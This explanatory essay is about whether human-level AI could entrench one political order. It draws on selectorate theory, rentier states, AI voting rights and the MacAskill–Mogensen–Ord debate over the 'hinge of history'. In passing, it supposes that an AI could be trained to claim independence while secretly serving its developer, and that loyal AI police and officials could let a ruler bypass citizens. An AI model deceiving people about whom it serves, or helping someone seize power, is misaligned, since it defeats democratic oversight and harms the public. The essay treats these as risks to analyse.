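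As an invented example, suppose a leader has $100 million to spend in a country of a million people. The leader can divide it among the winning coalition as private favours, or spend it on roads and clean water worth $300 to each person.

| Regime | Selectorate | Winning coalition | Private favour per supporter | Benefit per supporter from public goods |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Autocracy | 1,000,000 | 1,000 | $100,000 | $300 |
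| Monarchy | 1,000 | 501 | about $199,600 | $300 |
| Democracy | 1,000,000 | 500,001 | about $200 | $300 |

The autocrat and the monarch do better with favours, while the elected leader does better with roads. The two methods work equally well for a coalition of about 333,333, whose members would each get $300 in value either way. The roads produce $300 million in benefits, three times what they cost, so a leader who needs a majority to stay in office makes the country better off even if staying in office is their only goal.

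An autocrat can also keep most of the money. If a rival took over and picked 1,000 new supporters at random from the million, each current supporter would have only a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving another $100,000. That chance is worth $100, so the autocrat can keep them loyal by paying each slightly more than $100, or about $100,000 in total. A monarch's supporters would have about an even chance of joining the next coalition, so they can demand roughly half the budget.

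Goldstein and Salib see no obvious reason why the incentive to provide public goods would weaken as long as leaders need a majority. But loyal AI officials and soldiers could reduce the number of supporters a leader needs. In an interview, they discussed how this could make autocracy more competitive. It could also undermine a democracy. An elected leader needs a majority only if courts, officials and soldiers will enforce the election result. If AI did their work and obeyed the leader, the real winning coalition could shrink from 500,001 people to almost nobody, even if election law did not change.

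### Whether a state that taxes AI still needs its citizens

A rentier state gets most of its revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people. The Gulf monarchies can use this money to pay for public services and keep the elite and the army loyal, while asking little of their citizens and giving them little influence. *Gradual Disempowerment* argues that governments funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would similarly have little reason to represent their citizens.

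Goldstein and Salib reply that this misapplies the idea. The economist Hazem Beblawi, one of its originators, limited it to states that live on income from abroad and need only a few people to produce it. A Gulf state also owns its oil, but if citizens own the AI and pay tax on its profits, the government still depends on them. They could refuse to pay or shut down production, much as workers can strike today. Redistribution would also give ordinary people enough money to remain the main customers, so companies would still have to make what they want.

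The point about customers holds as long as redistribution continues, but people need political power to make it continue. The comparison with strikes is weaker. A government cannot easily take what striking workers withhold, because it is hard to force a surgeon or an engineer to work well. But if the owners shut down a data centre, a government with loyal police could seize it and restart it. Citizens have leverage over a government if they can withhold its income, whether or not that income comes from abroad.

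Norway also gets a large income from oil and gas, much of which the state owns, and its government has remained responsive to voters. Goldstein and Salib attribute this to its dependence on democratic consent and on private companies that help extract the oil. Another reason is that Norway was a well-established democracy before it found oil in 1969, whereas the Gulf's ruling families already held power when the money arrived. The contrast suggests that such income tends to strengthen whatever institutions a country already has, which is encouraging if human-level AI arrives in a healthy democracy. But Norwegians still run their economy, pay income tax and serve in the army, so their example cannot show how a government would treat citizens who did none of these things.

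The United Arab Emirates is closer to that situation in one respect, because foreigners do most of the work. The economist Sam Hammond discussed the country with Forethought as a preview of government after scarcity. Emirati citizens receive generous benefits but cannot vote their rulers out. People who lost their economic leverage might therefore live comfortably, but only as long as their rulers chose to provide for them.

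Much depends on who owns the AI. If cheap models could do most of the valuable work, millions of people might own them, and the government would rely on a wide range of taxpayers. Goldstein and Salib's reply is most convincing in this case. They add that redistribution would help spread ownership, since people could use the money to buy AI. A government could still seize the AI, but it would be taking it from a large part of the electorate.

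Goldstein and Salib think a democracy could still cope if one private company owned all the AI labour, because a majority could easily vote to regulate or expropriate such a small minority. They also expect early advantages to fade, as those of Standard Oil and U.S. Steel did. But the more easily voters could expropriate the company, the stronger its motive to prevent an election would be, and its systems might already be running part of the government. Von Knebel cites research suggesting that support for authoritarian government rises when wealth is harder to move beyond the reach of taxation. *When the Robots Rise*, published in The National Interest in 2016, similarly warned that automation could leave elites with too much to lose from democracy.

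If the government owned the dominant AI, it would be in much the same position as a Gulf monarchy. It would collect the income directly, no taxpayer could withhold it, and the same AI might run the police. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that democratic politics might be extremely different in this case. Norway, which has oil wealth and is still a democracy, gives some hope, but elections and courts would have to restrain a government that didn't depend on taxpayers for money.

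People might keep some leverage if their work stayed valuable. Suppose an hour of AI time is worth $1,000 in research, and an AI needs one hour to do accounts that take a person two hours. If AI time is scarce, hiring the person frees an hour for research, so her work is worth up to $500 an hour. If anybody can produce another hour of AI time for $1, her work is worth 50 cents an hour. Goldstein and Salib are right that *Gradual Disempowerment* does not settle which case is more likely. They also note that the argument for high wages fails if AI competes with people for something people need to survive, such as land or energy.

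### Autocracies and eroding democracies

The main argument in *AGI and Lock-in* assumes a dominant institution. Goldstein and Salib object that no such institution has ever existed, and that liberal systems are built to prevent one through elections, separated powers and individual rights. They see no reason for groups in a pluralist society to give permanent power to a single body when contracts, laws and elections already let them make binding agreements. They conclude that the likelihood of lock-in depends mainly on institutions, not on what AI can technically do.

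The separation of powers is a strong reason to doubt that free countries would agree to lock-in, but it limits only what a government can do to its own people. It doesn't limit how far the country can get ahead of others. Nineteenth-century Britain extended the vote at home while ruling an empire where most subjects couldn't vote. A democracy that came to dominate the world with AI could stay liberal for a while, but a later leader who overthrew its constitution would inherit that dominance.

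The race for AI could also damage the institutions that are supposed to prevent a dictatorship. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues that an American project to build superintelligence before China does would threaten liberal democracy even if it succeeded. Its developers would not be accountable to the public during the race, and afterwards democracy would depend on the goodwill and competence of the few people who controlled the system. Legislators and courts could in principle supervise such a project, but secrecy and haste would make this difficult.

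Goldstein and Salib's objection concerns human-level AI that emerges in liberal democracies. It applies little to an autocracy, which has no competitive elections or independent courts to stop a ruler from gathering more power. AI could help such a ruler stay in power and also erode the economic advantage that democracies have had. One study that von Knebel cites found that GDP per capita rose by about 20 per cent after countries became democratic, though the evidence that democracies innovate more is mixed. If AI did the innovating, autocracies might catch up, and other countries would be the main obstacle to their dominance.

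In an eroding democracy, the safeguards still exist but may no longer work. Another study that von Knebel cites found that only about a fifth of democracies avoided breakdown once they had started to become autocratic. Voters can sometimes remove a ruler even after years of decline, as they did in Hungary in 2026, when Viktor Orbán lost power after 16 years. Bálint Madlovics and Bálint Magyar, writing for Review of Democracy's *Histories and Futures of Liberalism*, argue that he left because he had suffered a devastating electoral defeat and lacked the capacity to use violence against people who had already mobilised, not because his regime had suddenly become democratic. Hungary supports Goldstein and Salib's faith in elections, since voters there removed an entrenched leader even on unequal terms. But an automated police force might give a future ruler the capacity for violence that Orbán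 lacked.

### Voters who can be copied

A liberal order might eventually have to decide whether to let AI systems vote. If some of them have interests of their own, excluding them could be unjust and would leave a powerful group with no peaceful way to protect itself. Goldstein and Salib would rather give the vote to AI systems with their own values than hand government over to a superintelligence.

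Copying an AI is quick and its maker can choose its preferences, whereas raising a human voter takes about eighteen years and parents have little control over their children's detailed political opinions. If every AI had a vote, one million AIs that doubled every month would outnumber 100 million human voters within seven months. Whoever could buy the most computing power could then win any election. A leader who could create a majority like this would no longer need to provide public goods to win votes.

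Goldstein and Salib suggest several remedies, including denying the vote to AI that only carries out a particular person's wishes, because its vote would duplicate that person's. This is sensible, but somebody would have to distinguish such systems from those with their own values, and a developer could train an AI to claim independence while secretly serving the developer.

The law could also cap the combined weight of AI votes. That would stop AI systems from outvoting humans, but a single bloc could still be very powerful. If AI votes made up 20 per cent of the total, someone who controlled all of them would need only slightly more than 37.5 per cent of the human vote to win a majority (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.375 = 0.5). The cap would also become hard to justify if AI systems outnumbered people a thousand to one and their interests mattered as much as people's.

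Limits on AI reproduction would address the cause of the problem, but a country that imposed them might grow more slowly than its rivals. It could instead let companies copy AI workers freely but limit how many copies become citizens. Another proposal is to give new AI systems randomly varied political views, so that nobody could mass-produce supporters. This would work only if people trusted whoever ran the process.

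Goldstein and Salib also mention a more troubling idea, installing basic liberal values in new AI voters. A government that designs its citizens to support the system resembles the dictator in MacAskill's example, whose subjects approve of the regime because somebody made them that way. The government might reply that it asks them to accept only the rules for settling disagreements, not a complete ideology. That defence would be stronger if the AI voters could still decide to change those rules.

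Many of these rules would probably have to be in a constitution, like the US Bill of Rights, so that an ordinary majority could not repeal them. Goldstein and Salib argue that everybody should prefer such rules if manufacturing votes is costly, the winner is uncertain and the contest to manufacture them would probably destroy democracy. This is plausible before anybody has a clear advantage. A group that already owned most of the computing power would have much less reason to agree, so countries would do better to adopt the rules early. But they would then be making a hard-to-change decision about which minds may vote without yet knowing whether AI systems have any wellbeing to protect.

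## Whether the present is the most influential time in history

Premise 6 is that the decision between the two futures falls in this period and that people living in it can affect the result. MacAskill gave the best-known reasons for doubting claims like this in *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, though he has since changed his mind about some of them. He was arguing against the bolder claim that people alive now are among the most influential who will ever live. His arguments are still relevant to premise 6, because anyone who expects a few decades to settle the order of civilisation has to explain why it would be these decades.

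### What makes a time influential

MacAskill defines the influentialness of a time as the expected good a person can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time rather than investing it. Investing includes both saving money and using time to recruit more people who want to do good impartially. He wanted to help such people decide whether to give now or later. At a real return of 5 per cent a year, money grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If that return is only one percentage point above world economic growth, the savings' share of the world economy also grows sevenfold. Civilisation might last for billions of years, so a longtermist loses very little by waiting two centuries and needs a special reason to spend anything now.

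On this definition, influence depends on what people could do, whether or not they do it. MacAskill imagines someone in 1910 who knew what Hitler would do and could have talked him out of politics, but chose not to. That person would count as highly influential despite changing nothing. Influence also depends on knowledge, so the hunter-gatherer in his other example lived at a pivotal time without being influential. People today might lack influence because they have no unusual opportunities, or because they don't understand the ones they have.

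How much influence a person can have in a period also differs from how important the period's events are. In *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, the 2019 forum post that grew into the paper, MacAskill suggests that the twentieth century may have been more important than the seventeenth, but that one altruist might have achieved more in the seventeenth, when there were about a fifth as many people.

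He compares people at different times by how reliably they turn resources into good results. Suppose a unit of resources produces one unit of value if used well. If someone has a 60 per cent chance of using it well and a person born later would have an 80 per cent chance, passing it on is worth 0.2 units more than using it now.

### Extinction risk and value lock-in

If either of MacAskill's two pictures, the Time of Perils and Value Lock-In, is right, the present could be the most influential time in history. In the Time of Perils, humanity is in unusual danger of destroying itself, but a high risk of extinction alone does not make the present special. If the risk will be even higher later, the later period matters more. If it stays high forever, humanity probably has no long future to protect. And if people can't reduce the risk, it gives them no influence.

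On the Value Lock-In view, what happens in a few decades will determine almost everything that matters for the fate of the universe, and those decades are about to begin. MacAskill calls this claim astonishing. The underlying idea is older than the worry about AI. In *The Abolition of Man*, which the 2019 post quotes at length, C. S. Lewis imagined an age in which people learned to make their descendants whatever they pleased, and so gained power over every later age. A few hundred people would hold that power.

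### The base-rate argument

MacAskill's first argument has four steps.

1. Before looking at any evidence, people should reason as if they were equally likely to be anyone who ever lives.
2. If civilisation survives, the number of people who ever live will be astronomical.
3. The prior chance of being among the million most influential is therefore tiny.
4. The evidence is too weak to raise that chance to a significant one.

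The first step is Bostrom's Self-Sampling Assumption. For example, Scotland has about 5.4 million people, so someone there should initially assume they have a 100 in 5.4 million chance of being among its 100 funniest.

For the second step, MacAskill notes that the Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years. At only a billion people per century, 10,000 trillion people would be still to come. If people also settled one in a thousand of the Milky Way's stars, and each star supported that many people over time, the total would be a trillion trillion.

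If a trillion trillion people are still to come, the chance of being among the million most influential is one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. MacAskill also considers a future of only a hundred trillion people, which requires no space travel. The chance is then one in 100 million.

The last step uses the Bayes factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Raising a probability from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 takes a Bayes factor of about 10 million. A randomised trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance provides a factor of about 3, and statisticians call a factor of 100 decisive. The arguments for either worldview are informal claims about the future, mostly without data or well-understood mechanisms, and outsiders have done little to test them. MacAskill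 can't see how such arguments could provide a Bayes factor more than three million times that of the trial.

That comparison overstates the gap, because the Bayes factors of independent pieces of evidence multiply. Fifteen independent trials with a factor of 3 each would give a combined factor of about 14 million. But most of the arguments about AI rest on the same few assumptions, so they are far from independent.

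### Why MacAskill finds the claim fishy

Any particular order of a shuffled pack of cards has only about a 1 in 10⁶⁸ chance of appearing, but a dealer who sees a jumbled order has no reason to doubt it. If the cards come out in perfect order, from the two to the ace in each suit, the dealer should suspect that nobody shuffled them. That order is no less likely than any other from a shuffled pack, but it has a plausible alternative explanation. MacAskill calls unlikely claims with such an explanation "fishy". If people seem to be living at the hinge of history, the alternative explanation is that they have reasoned badly.

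In a rough calculation in 2019, he assumed that people living at the most influential time would certainly have evidence that seemed to show it, and that people in any other century would have a 1 per cent chance of equally convincing evidence. He thought 1 per cent was conservative, because the birth of Christianity, the Reformation, the industrial revolution or the world wars could have seemed momentous to people at the time. The Bayes factor is then 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 only to about 1 in 1,000.

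He also gives reasons to expect mistakes. Current events are vivid, while future ones involve technologies nobody has heard of. People who want governments to take extinction more seriously have a motive to exaggerate the danger. People have also often overestimated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles, though he admits these examples are only anecdotes.

His historical example is Li Si, the minister who later advised the First Emperor to burn books. Li Si urged the ruler of Qin to conquer the other states at once, calling it "the one moment in 10,000 ages". He warned that if the ruler hesitated, the feudal lords would unite and nobody could ever annex their territories. Li Si was right that Qin could win and that its victory would matter. But he had good evidence only about his own time and almost none about the ages he was comparing it with, and he was wrong that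 such a chance would come only once. By 202 BC, less than twenty years after Qin's victory, the founder of the Han dynasty had defeated his own rivals and reunited the country.

### The argument from growing knowledge

MacAskill's second argument, which does not depend on a prior, is that later generations should be more influential than this one. He claims that influence has risen over time, mainly because people have learned more, and that they will keep learning.

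MacAskill compares the present with 1600, when a well-educated European believed that witches could summon storms and that werewolves lived in Belgium. That person knew nothing of the risk from asteroids and could have done nothing about it. They would also have thought slavery natural and torture acceptable, so even a sincere attempt to improve the distant future might have done harm. MacAskill would much rather they had passed their money on to people today. He thinks the same is true of 1970, though less clearly. Scientists did not develop the idea of a nuclear winter until the 1980s, and population ethics became a serious field only after 1984.

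People today still can't predict how AI will develop or how well civilisation would recover from a collapse, and they have no good theory of how to value a tiny chance of an enormous benefit. MacAskill doesn't conclude from this that every generation should save its resources for later ones, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation has less of the future left to affect.

Shulman, who co-wrote *AGI and Lock-in*, objected in the comments on the 2019 post that the first people to work on a neglected problem can achieve the most. Eradicating smallpox did more good for its cost than the health programmes that donors fund today, and founding a field such as AI safety is worth far more per person than later expanding it by 1 per cent. He also pointed out that Alan Turing and other computing pioneers had discussed the possibility of machines as intelligent as people, so an altruist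 of their time could have started work. In his paper, MacAskill replies to the smallpox example that donors at the time could not have known which programmes would succeed so well.

The argument is also weaker if lock-in is near, because knowledge gives people influence only while they still have something to decide. Historians living under a dictator whom nobody can remove might understand exactly what people should have done in the 2020s but be unable to use that knowledge. One would expect a steady rise in influence up to now whether the rise continues or stops abruptly at a lock-in.

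### One planet and unusually fast growth

MacAskill grants that the present is objectively unusual in two ways. The first is that everyone lives on one planet, whereas a civilisation that settled the galaxy would be spread across many. A single disaster could therefore end civilisation. Each person also controls a larger share of civilisation's resources than anyone could later, and can reach nearly everyone else almost instantly, while a message to the nearest star system takes about four years. He thinks living on one planet should move people a long way from the prior.

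He then qualifies the argument that living on one planet makes this century unusually influential. The chance of an asteroid impact in any year is roughly 1 in 100 million, and an impact would probably leave survivors. Hostile superintelligence is a greater danger, but a second planet would offer little protection from it. Humanity might also remain on Earth, or at least within the solar system, for tens of thousands of years, so living on one planet doesn't distinguish this century from the next hundred centuries.

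The second oddity is growth, which he considers the best argument for the claim. The world economy grows by around 3.5 per cent a year. If it grew by only 2 per cent a year for 10,000 years, it would be about 10⁸⁶ times its present size, or 10¹⁹ times today's output for every atom in the galaxy. Growth must therefore slow down, so the present belongs to a brief period of unusually fast growth. Civilisation invents things faster during such a period, so it is more likely to discover whichever technology decides its fate. Someone who thinks there is even a 10 per cent chance that the most influential time falls in a period of fast growth should think there is at least a 10 per cent chance that it falls within these 10,000 years.

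But 10,000 years is a hundred centuries, and MacAskill stresses that nothing in this argument favours the current one. Rapid change can also reduce the influence of people with distant goals, because it ruins long-term plans. He concludes in the paper that the most influential people may well live within the next few thousand years, but have probably not been born yet.

### Mogensen's objections

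Mogensen (2022), in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, rejects both arguments. He first objects that MacAskill addresses a different claim from Parfit's. Parfit thought the present was decisive partly because humanity might not survive it. MacAskill's version assumes an astronomical number of future people, so anyone who knew it was true would have no reason to worry about extinction.

One could fix this by requiring only that the expected number of people is astronomical, but Mogensen shows that the base-rate argument then fails. Let N be the number of present and future people, in millions. The prior chance of being among the million most influential of them is the expected value of 1/N, which can be far larger than 1 divided by the expected value of N. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that the current 7.7 billion people are the last generation. That possibility alone contributes 0.1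 × 1/7,700, or 1 in 77,000, to the prior, which is about thirteen orders of magnitude more than one in a million trillion.

In a note added to the 2019 post in March 2020, MacAskill had clarified that he was assessing the combined claim that this is the most influential century and that an enormous future lies ahead, since both worldviews imply that such a future is probable if people act wisely. His arithmetic holds for the combined claim, but that claim leaves out the futures in which humanity dies soon, which are the focus of the Time of Perils view. Mogensen's correction helps the Value Lock-In view less, because a permanent dictatorship could have trillions of subjects, and the prior chance of living just before it began would still be tiny.

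Mogensen also considers people in the past. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the chance of being among the million most influential so far is at most 1 in 100,000. He replies that nobody can send resources to the dead, and that MacAskill himself believes the present is more influential than any earlier time. This is a problem for the argument from growing knowledge, because the Self-Sampling Assumption makes it very unlikely that we live at the most influential time so far.

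Mogensen's other objections concern MacAskill's definition of influence. It seems odd that later people should have more influence than earlier people, who shape everything later people can do. MacAskill avoids this by counting much of that effect as investment. His argument therefore needs a clear line between investing and spending, and Mogensen can't find one. Time spent recruiting altruists counts as investment, but changing a society's values in other ways apparently counts as spending. If investing meant doing anything for the sake of the distant future, longtermists would always be investing, and there would be no question of when to stop.

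It is also unclear whose beliefs determine the expected good that someone in 1600 could do. MacAskill says he uses present-day probabilities, yet he treats the ignorance of people in 1600 as reducing the good they could do. Mogensen suggests resolving this by asking what they would have chosen, given their own beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good, and then judging that choice by present-day beliefs.

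Even with that repair, a rise in the good that spending can do is not by itself a reason to wait, because the good that investing can do may have risen equally fast, leaving the two still equal today. Mogensen is right about this, and MacAskill's comparisons with 1600 and 1970 measure only one of the two quantities. But Mogensen's objection only removes an argument for waiting and is not a reason to act now.

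### Ord's prior

Ord, also commenting on the 2019 post, argued that MacAskill's conclusion depends mostly on his choice of prior. Ord agreed that no available evidence could overcome such a low prior, but thought the prior should favour early times. Extinction or lock-in can happen only once. If the chance of such an event is the same in every century until it happens, it is more likely to happen in the tenth century than in the thousandth.

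Ord used Laplace's rule of succession to show how much this matters. If an event with an unknown but constant chance has not happened in n periods, the rule gives it a chance of 1/(n + 2) in the next. Humans have existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance of a decisive event this century is 1 in 2,002. A variant that Ord prefers halves that. He also thinks one should count lives instead of years. He estimated that about a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, which raises the chance to roughly 5 per cent, or 2.5 per cent on his preferred variant.

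MacAskill answered that Laplace's rule gives absurd results for similar questions. The first person ever to live would have to assign a 50 per cent chance to being the strongest person ever, even if they expected billions of successors. If everybody knew there would be exactly three people, the chances the rule assigns to each being the most influential would add up to three-quarters, when they should add up to one. The result also depends on whether counting starts at the origin of humans, of mammals or of industry. The rule would also seem to give equal chances to a lock-in of fascist values, of Kantian values, and of any values at all, which is inconsistent.

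Ord replied that he would use the rule for events that prevent their own recurrence, after giving each kind of event a suitable starting probability. He would not use it for strength, or for any other quality that an early person could have without affecting who has it later. He also argued that MacAskill's prior proves too much. If this century might be humanity's last, it would be no surprise if it were among the most influential. A prior that almost rules out this century being special therefore also almost rules out extinction or lock-in within it, and Ord argued that nobody can reach that conclusion just by counting people.

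Ord admitted that his own prior also has a problem, because it gives only a 1 in 2,001 chance that 2,000 centuries would pass without a decisive event. MacAskill suggested that such a long wait should persuade Ord that the chance per century is very low. In the published paper, MacAskill calls Ord's proposal a red herring, because the real reasons to favour early times, such as the fact that we live on only one planet, belong in the evidence and not in the prior.

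The next table shows how far apart the starting points are. The claims differ slightly from row to row, and the last column gives the result of the same calculation for each.

| Starting point | Claim | Prior chance | Bayes factor needed to reach 10% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MacAskill, a trillion trillion people to come | Among the million most influential people | 1 in a million trillion | about 10¹⁷ |
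| MacAskill, a hundred trillion people to come | Among the million most influential people | 1 in 100 million | about 11 million |
| Mogensen, 10% chance of a last generation | Among the million most influential people | at least 1 in 77,000 | at most about 8,600 |
| MacAskill in 2019 | Living in the most influential century | 1 in 100,000 | about 11,000 |
| Ord, counting centuries | A decisive event this century | 1 in 2,002 | about 220 |
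| Ord, counting people | A decisive event this century | about 1 in 20 | about 2 |

Someone unsure which prior is right might mix them. Giving Ord's 5 per cent figure a weight of only 1 per cent yields a chance of at least 1 in 2,000, far above MacAskill's. Ord made this point, but later conceded that the effect might shrink or vanish if one mixed the priors before taking account of the 2,000 uneventful centuries. He also said that once both sides accept a prior that falls over time, neither can settle the matter from the prior alone.

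### Whether a story about AI escapes the argument

The base-rate argument treats the hinge of history as a point somewhere in a vast future, with nothing to identify it. Defenders of the Value Lock-In view say it comes when somebody builds human-level AI. If so, the probability that it is now has to be estimated differently.

Suppose a hundred trillion people will ever live, and 10 billion of them are alive when human-level AI arrives. The chance of being one of those 10 billion is 1 in 10,000, whether or not AI's arrival settles civilisation's political order. Someone who learns that they live at that time has learned something surprising, but it is equally surprising in both cases, so it is not evidence for either. If they thought beforehand that there was a 20 per cent chance that AI's arrival would be decisive, they should still think so.

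By the same reasoning, Neil Armstrong did not need to doubt that he was the first person on the Moon, because he could see where he was, even though hardly anyone out of trillions could be that person. People today can likewise see that companies are building increasingly capable AI without needing a theory about the whole of history.

So a specific causal story escapes the astronomically low prior if there is independent evidence that the event in the story is near, but it is still open to the charge of fishiness. The 20 per cent comes from the kind of informal argument that MacAskill distrusts, and a person who lives when AI arrives is more likely than anyone else to exaggerate its importance. This is a reason to discount the arguments for premises 2 to 5, perhaps heavily, but not by a factor of a million.

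The 2019 post also raised a suspicion that the paper leaves out. Descendants with enormous computing power might repeatedly simulate the most important period of their history, just as historians now study the industrial revolution more than fourth-century Indonesia. People who seem to live at the hinge would then probably be inside a simulation, with little future to influence. Shulman replied with an example in which people at the real hinge affect 10⁶⁰ future lives and their descendants simulate them 10⁵⁰ times. Almost everyone who seems to be at the hinge is then simulated, but the real ones can do so much good that it is still the main consideration in the decision they all face.

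### How MacAskill changed his mind

In 2019 MacAskill estimated a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance that this is the most influential century, though he called the numbers very made-up and unstable. By 2025 he was working mainly on how to prepare for human-level AI, and an 80,000 Hours interviewer asked him what had happened to his scepticism.

MacAskill answered by contrasting the "outside view", in which people assume that long-standing trends will continue and that the present is unlikely to be special, with the "inside view", in which they try to understand the mechanism behind events. In early 2020, someone who took the exponential growth of coronavirus infections seriously could see that the world was about to change drastically, although most other trends had been stable for decades. MacAskill had been comparing the two approaches informally, and thought that certain people who reasoned from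 mechanisms had been consistently right about the pandemic, the arrival of vaccines, solar power and progress in AI. Some of them had invested based on their predictions and done far better than the market.

He also thought the evidence about AI had improved enormously. AI systems were doing well on tests of machine-learning research, and researchers had documented rapid growth in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. He also argued that the next five to ten years are special because investment in AI is growing from a tiny share of the economy to a large one, which can happen only once. For example, if investment began at 1 per cent of world output and tripled every year while output stayed the same, it would exceed all output within five years. Like the 10,000-year calculation, this shows that current growth can't last, but it singles out a decade instead of a hundred centuries, which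 resolves the main reservation he had about fast growth in his paper.

His test of the two approaches is weaker evidence. He wished he had done it formally, and it is easy to remember the successes of people one admires. The successes were also predictions about the next few months or years, which people soon checked. Skill at forecasting infections or computing power does not necessarily give someone special insight into whether a regime would last for a million years. MacAskill acknowledged that superforecasters tend to take the outside view and do not share many of his opinions. On the speed of AI progress, at least, his view has so far held up better than theirs, since Todd found that superforecasters had underestimated it more than anyone else.

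### What a third of the variance means

In *Persistent Path-Dependence*, a Forethought essay of August 2025, MacAskill estimates that the expected variance in the future's value will fall by about a third this century. Suppose that the future will turn out either worthless (0) or as good as possible (1), and that each is now equally likely. The variance is 0.25, and a fall of a third would bring it to about 0.167. This could happen if the century had a one in three chance of settling the outcome completely and otherwise left the odds unchanged. It could also happen if the century were certain to shift the chance of the good outcome to either 79 or 21 per cent, with equal probability. The expected variance falls by the same amount in both cases, but only the first might involve an irreversible lock-in.

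Measured this way, the expected reductions from this century and all later ones can't add up to more than the present variance, so at most three centuries can account for a third each. If MacAskill is right, this century is among the top three from now on, out of perhaps ten million on Earth alone. That is an extraordinary departure from the prior in his paper, though a later century could still reduce the variance more.

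However, the figure measures how much gets decided, not how much anyone can deliberately change. A coin toss that settled the fate of the world would remove all the variance but give nobody any influence. In the hinge paper's terms, a large fall in variance makes a century pivotal. For the century to be influential, people must also know which outcome is better and how to bring it about. MacAskill looks for predictable effects to meet the first condition.

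The third is a judgement based on several others, not on a formal model. He cites the forecasting site Metaculus, which put the chance of human-level AI, on one definition, at 77 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2100. He thinks it more likely than not that advanced AI would then bring explosive technological and industrial growth, and expects that growth to leave one country or alliance far more powerful than all others. He also expects some of the people in charge to use the means of lock-in once they have them, because people in power have often tried to keep it.

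If there is a 90 per cent chance of human-level AI this century, and a 60 per cent chance that explosive growth follows, the chance of both is 54 per cent. For this route alone to cut the expected variance by a third, explosive growth would have to remove about 62 per cent of the variance if it happened. Someone who accepts the forecasts but thinks that growth would remove only a tenth would expect the variance to fall by about 5 per cent. The estimate therefore depends on the case for premises 2 and 4 at least as much as on when AI arrives. MacAskill says he is not confident that the events he describes will occur.

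### Influential enough to act on

In his paper, MacAskill gives two objections to the idea that the present could be influential enough to justify acting even if a later time will be more influential. First, on the view he associates with Bostrom and Yudkowsky, the arrival of superintelligence decides everything that follows, so anyone who finds it too implausible to believe that this is the most influential time must also reject that view. Second, if a later time offers better opportunities, an altruist should pass resources on to that time.

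The first reply applies to a particular theory of superintelligence that premise 6 does not need. The second is more serious, but only times that savings can reach are relevant. MacAskill allows for this by considering the narrower claim that people today are among the most influential of those who will live in the next thousand years. That claim has a much higher prior probability, though he still found it unlikely in the paper because the next few centuries seemed much like this one.

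Savings are also useless if somebody settles the outcome before anyone spends them. At 5 per cent a year, money grows by 63 per cent in ten years. If opportunities stay equally good until the outcome is settled, waiting ten years is better only if the chance that it is settled by then is below about 39 per cent. Over 200 years, savings would grow about 17,000-fold, so they could be worth keeping even if there were only a 1 in 1,000 chance that anything remained to decide. Whether to wait depends heavily on how soon the decision might come and whether savings would survive until then. MacAskill follows a model by the economist Philip Trammell that counts the risk of extinction or lock-in separately from influentialness, so a later time could be more influential by his definition even if the present were the right time to spend.

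Resources can also be split between more and less influential periods. The first people to work on a problem usually take its best opportunities, so additional resources do less good. Shulman noted that if returns diminish in a standard way (logarithmically), a period with ten times the influence of another should get ten times the spending, which still leaves some for the less influential period.

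A small chance that the present is the most influential time might also be enough to justify acting on it. Even in 2019, MacAskill thought it plausible that longtermists should put significant resources into whatever would be best if this were the most influential time, whether they gave that a 30 per cent or a 0.1 per cent chance. The smaller the chance, the more this argument depends on multiplying a tiny probability by an enormous value, which his paper lists as an unsolved problem. People who care mainly about those alive today can avoid this problem. If a small group might use AI to seize their country within the next twenty years, they have reason to prevent it, however influential people in the distant future turn out to be.

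## What people propose to do if the period is decisive

People who think human-level AI could settle civilisation's political order disagree about how to prepare for it, mainly over who should control the most capable AI and how fast anyone should build it. The table lists four responses, which a government could combine.

| Response | How it would work | Main supporters | Strongest objection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
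| Democracies keep the lead | Fast development and chip controls stop autocracies from dominating | Aschenbrenner, Amodei | Whoever captures the leading democracy inherits its lead |
| A coalition builds advanced AI | Several governments run one project and can block one another's abuses | MacAskill, Hadshar | The project would itself be extremely powerful |
| Everyone slows down | Companies, then countries, agree on a pace that safety work can match | Amodei | A rival could carry on in secret and win |
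| Limits on every holder of AI | Audits, several suppliers, and AI that refuses to help with coups | Davidson, Finnveden, Hadshar | The people under the limits may be able to remove them |

### Keeping democracies ahead

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei proposed an "entente" of democracies that would secure its own supply of chips, deny them to its adversaries and develop AI fast enough to gain military superiority. It would offer a share of AI's benefits to countries that supported it, until even its adversaries were better off accepting the offer than competing. A few months earlier, Leopold Aschenbrenner had argued for an American lead, partly for safety. He thought a country two years ahead could stop to fix a dangerous system, which it might not dare to do if it were only two months ahead.

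Amodei made a similar case in a January 2026 essay. According to Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes*, he wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe. These aims conflict whenever making a system safe takes longer than the democracies' lead over the autocracies.

MacAskill's Forethought essay *How to Make the Future Better* suggests how a country could use its lead in AI to go slower. Once AI began to speed up its own development, the government could choose not to pool different companies' chips, even though pooling them would roughly triple the computing power available for the largest training runs. It could also keep people involved in every important decision. China might agree to let the United States go first if the Americans made credible promises to share power and wealth and to respect Chinese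 sovereignty. MacAskill calls this a hard ask but thinks it would serve both sides, because a guaranteed 80 per cent of an enormous pie is much better than an 80 per cent chance of all of it and a 20 per cent chance of nothing.

The main weakness of relying on a democracy to lead in AI is that whoever governs the country would control that lead. MacAskill thinks even a democracy could well become autocratic once it no longer needs its people's labour. He would therefore accept a single leading country only if power within it stayed divided, for example among several AI companies.

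### Building it together

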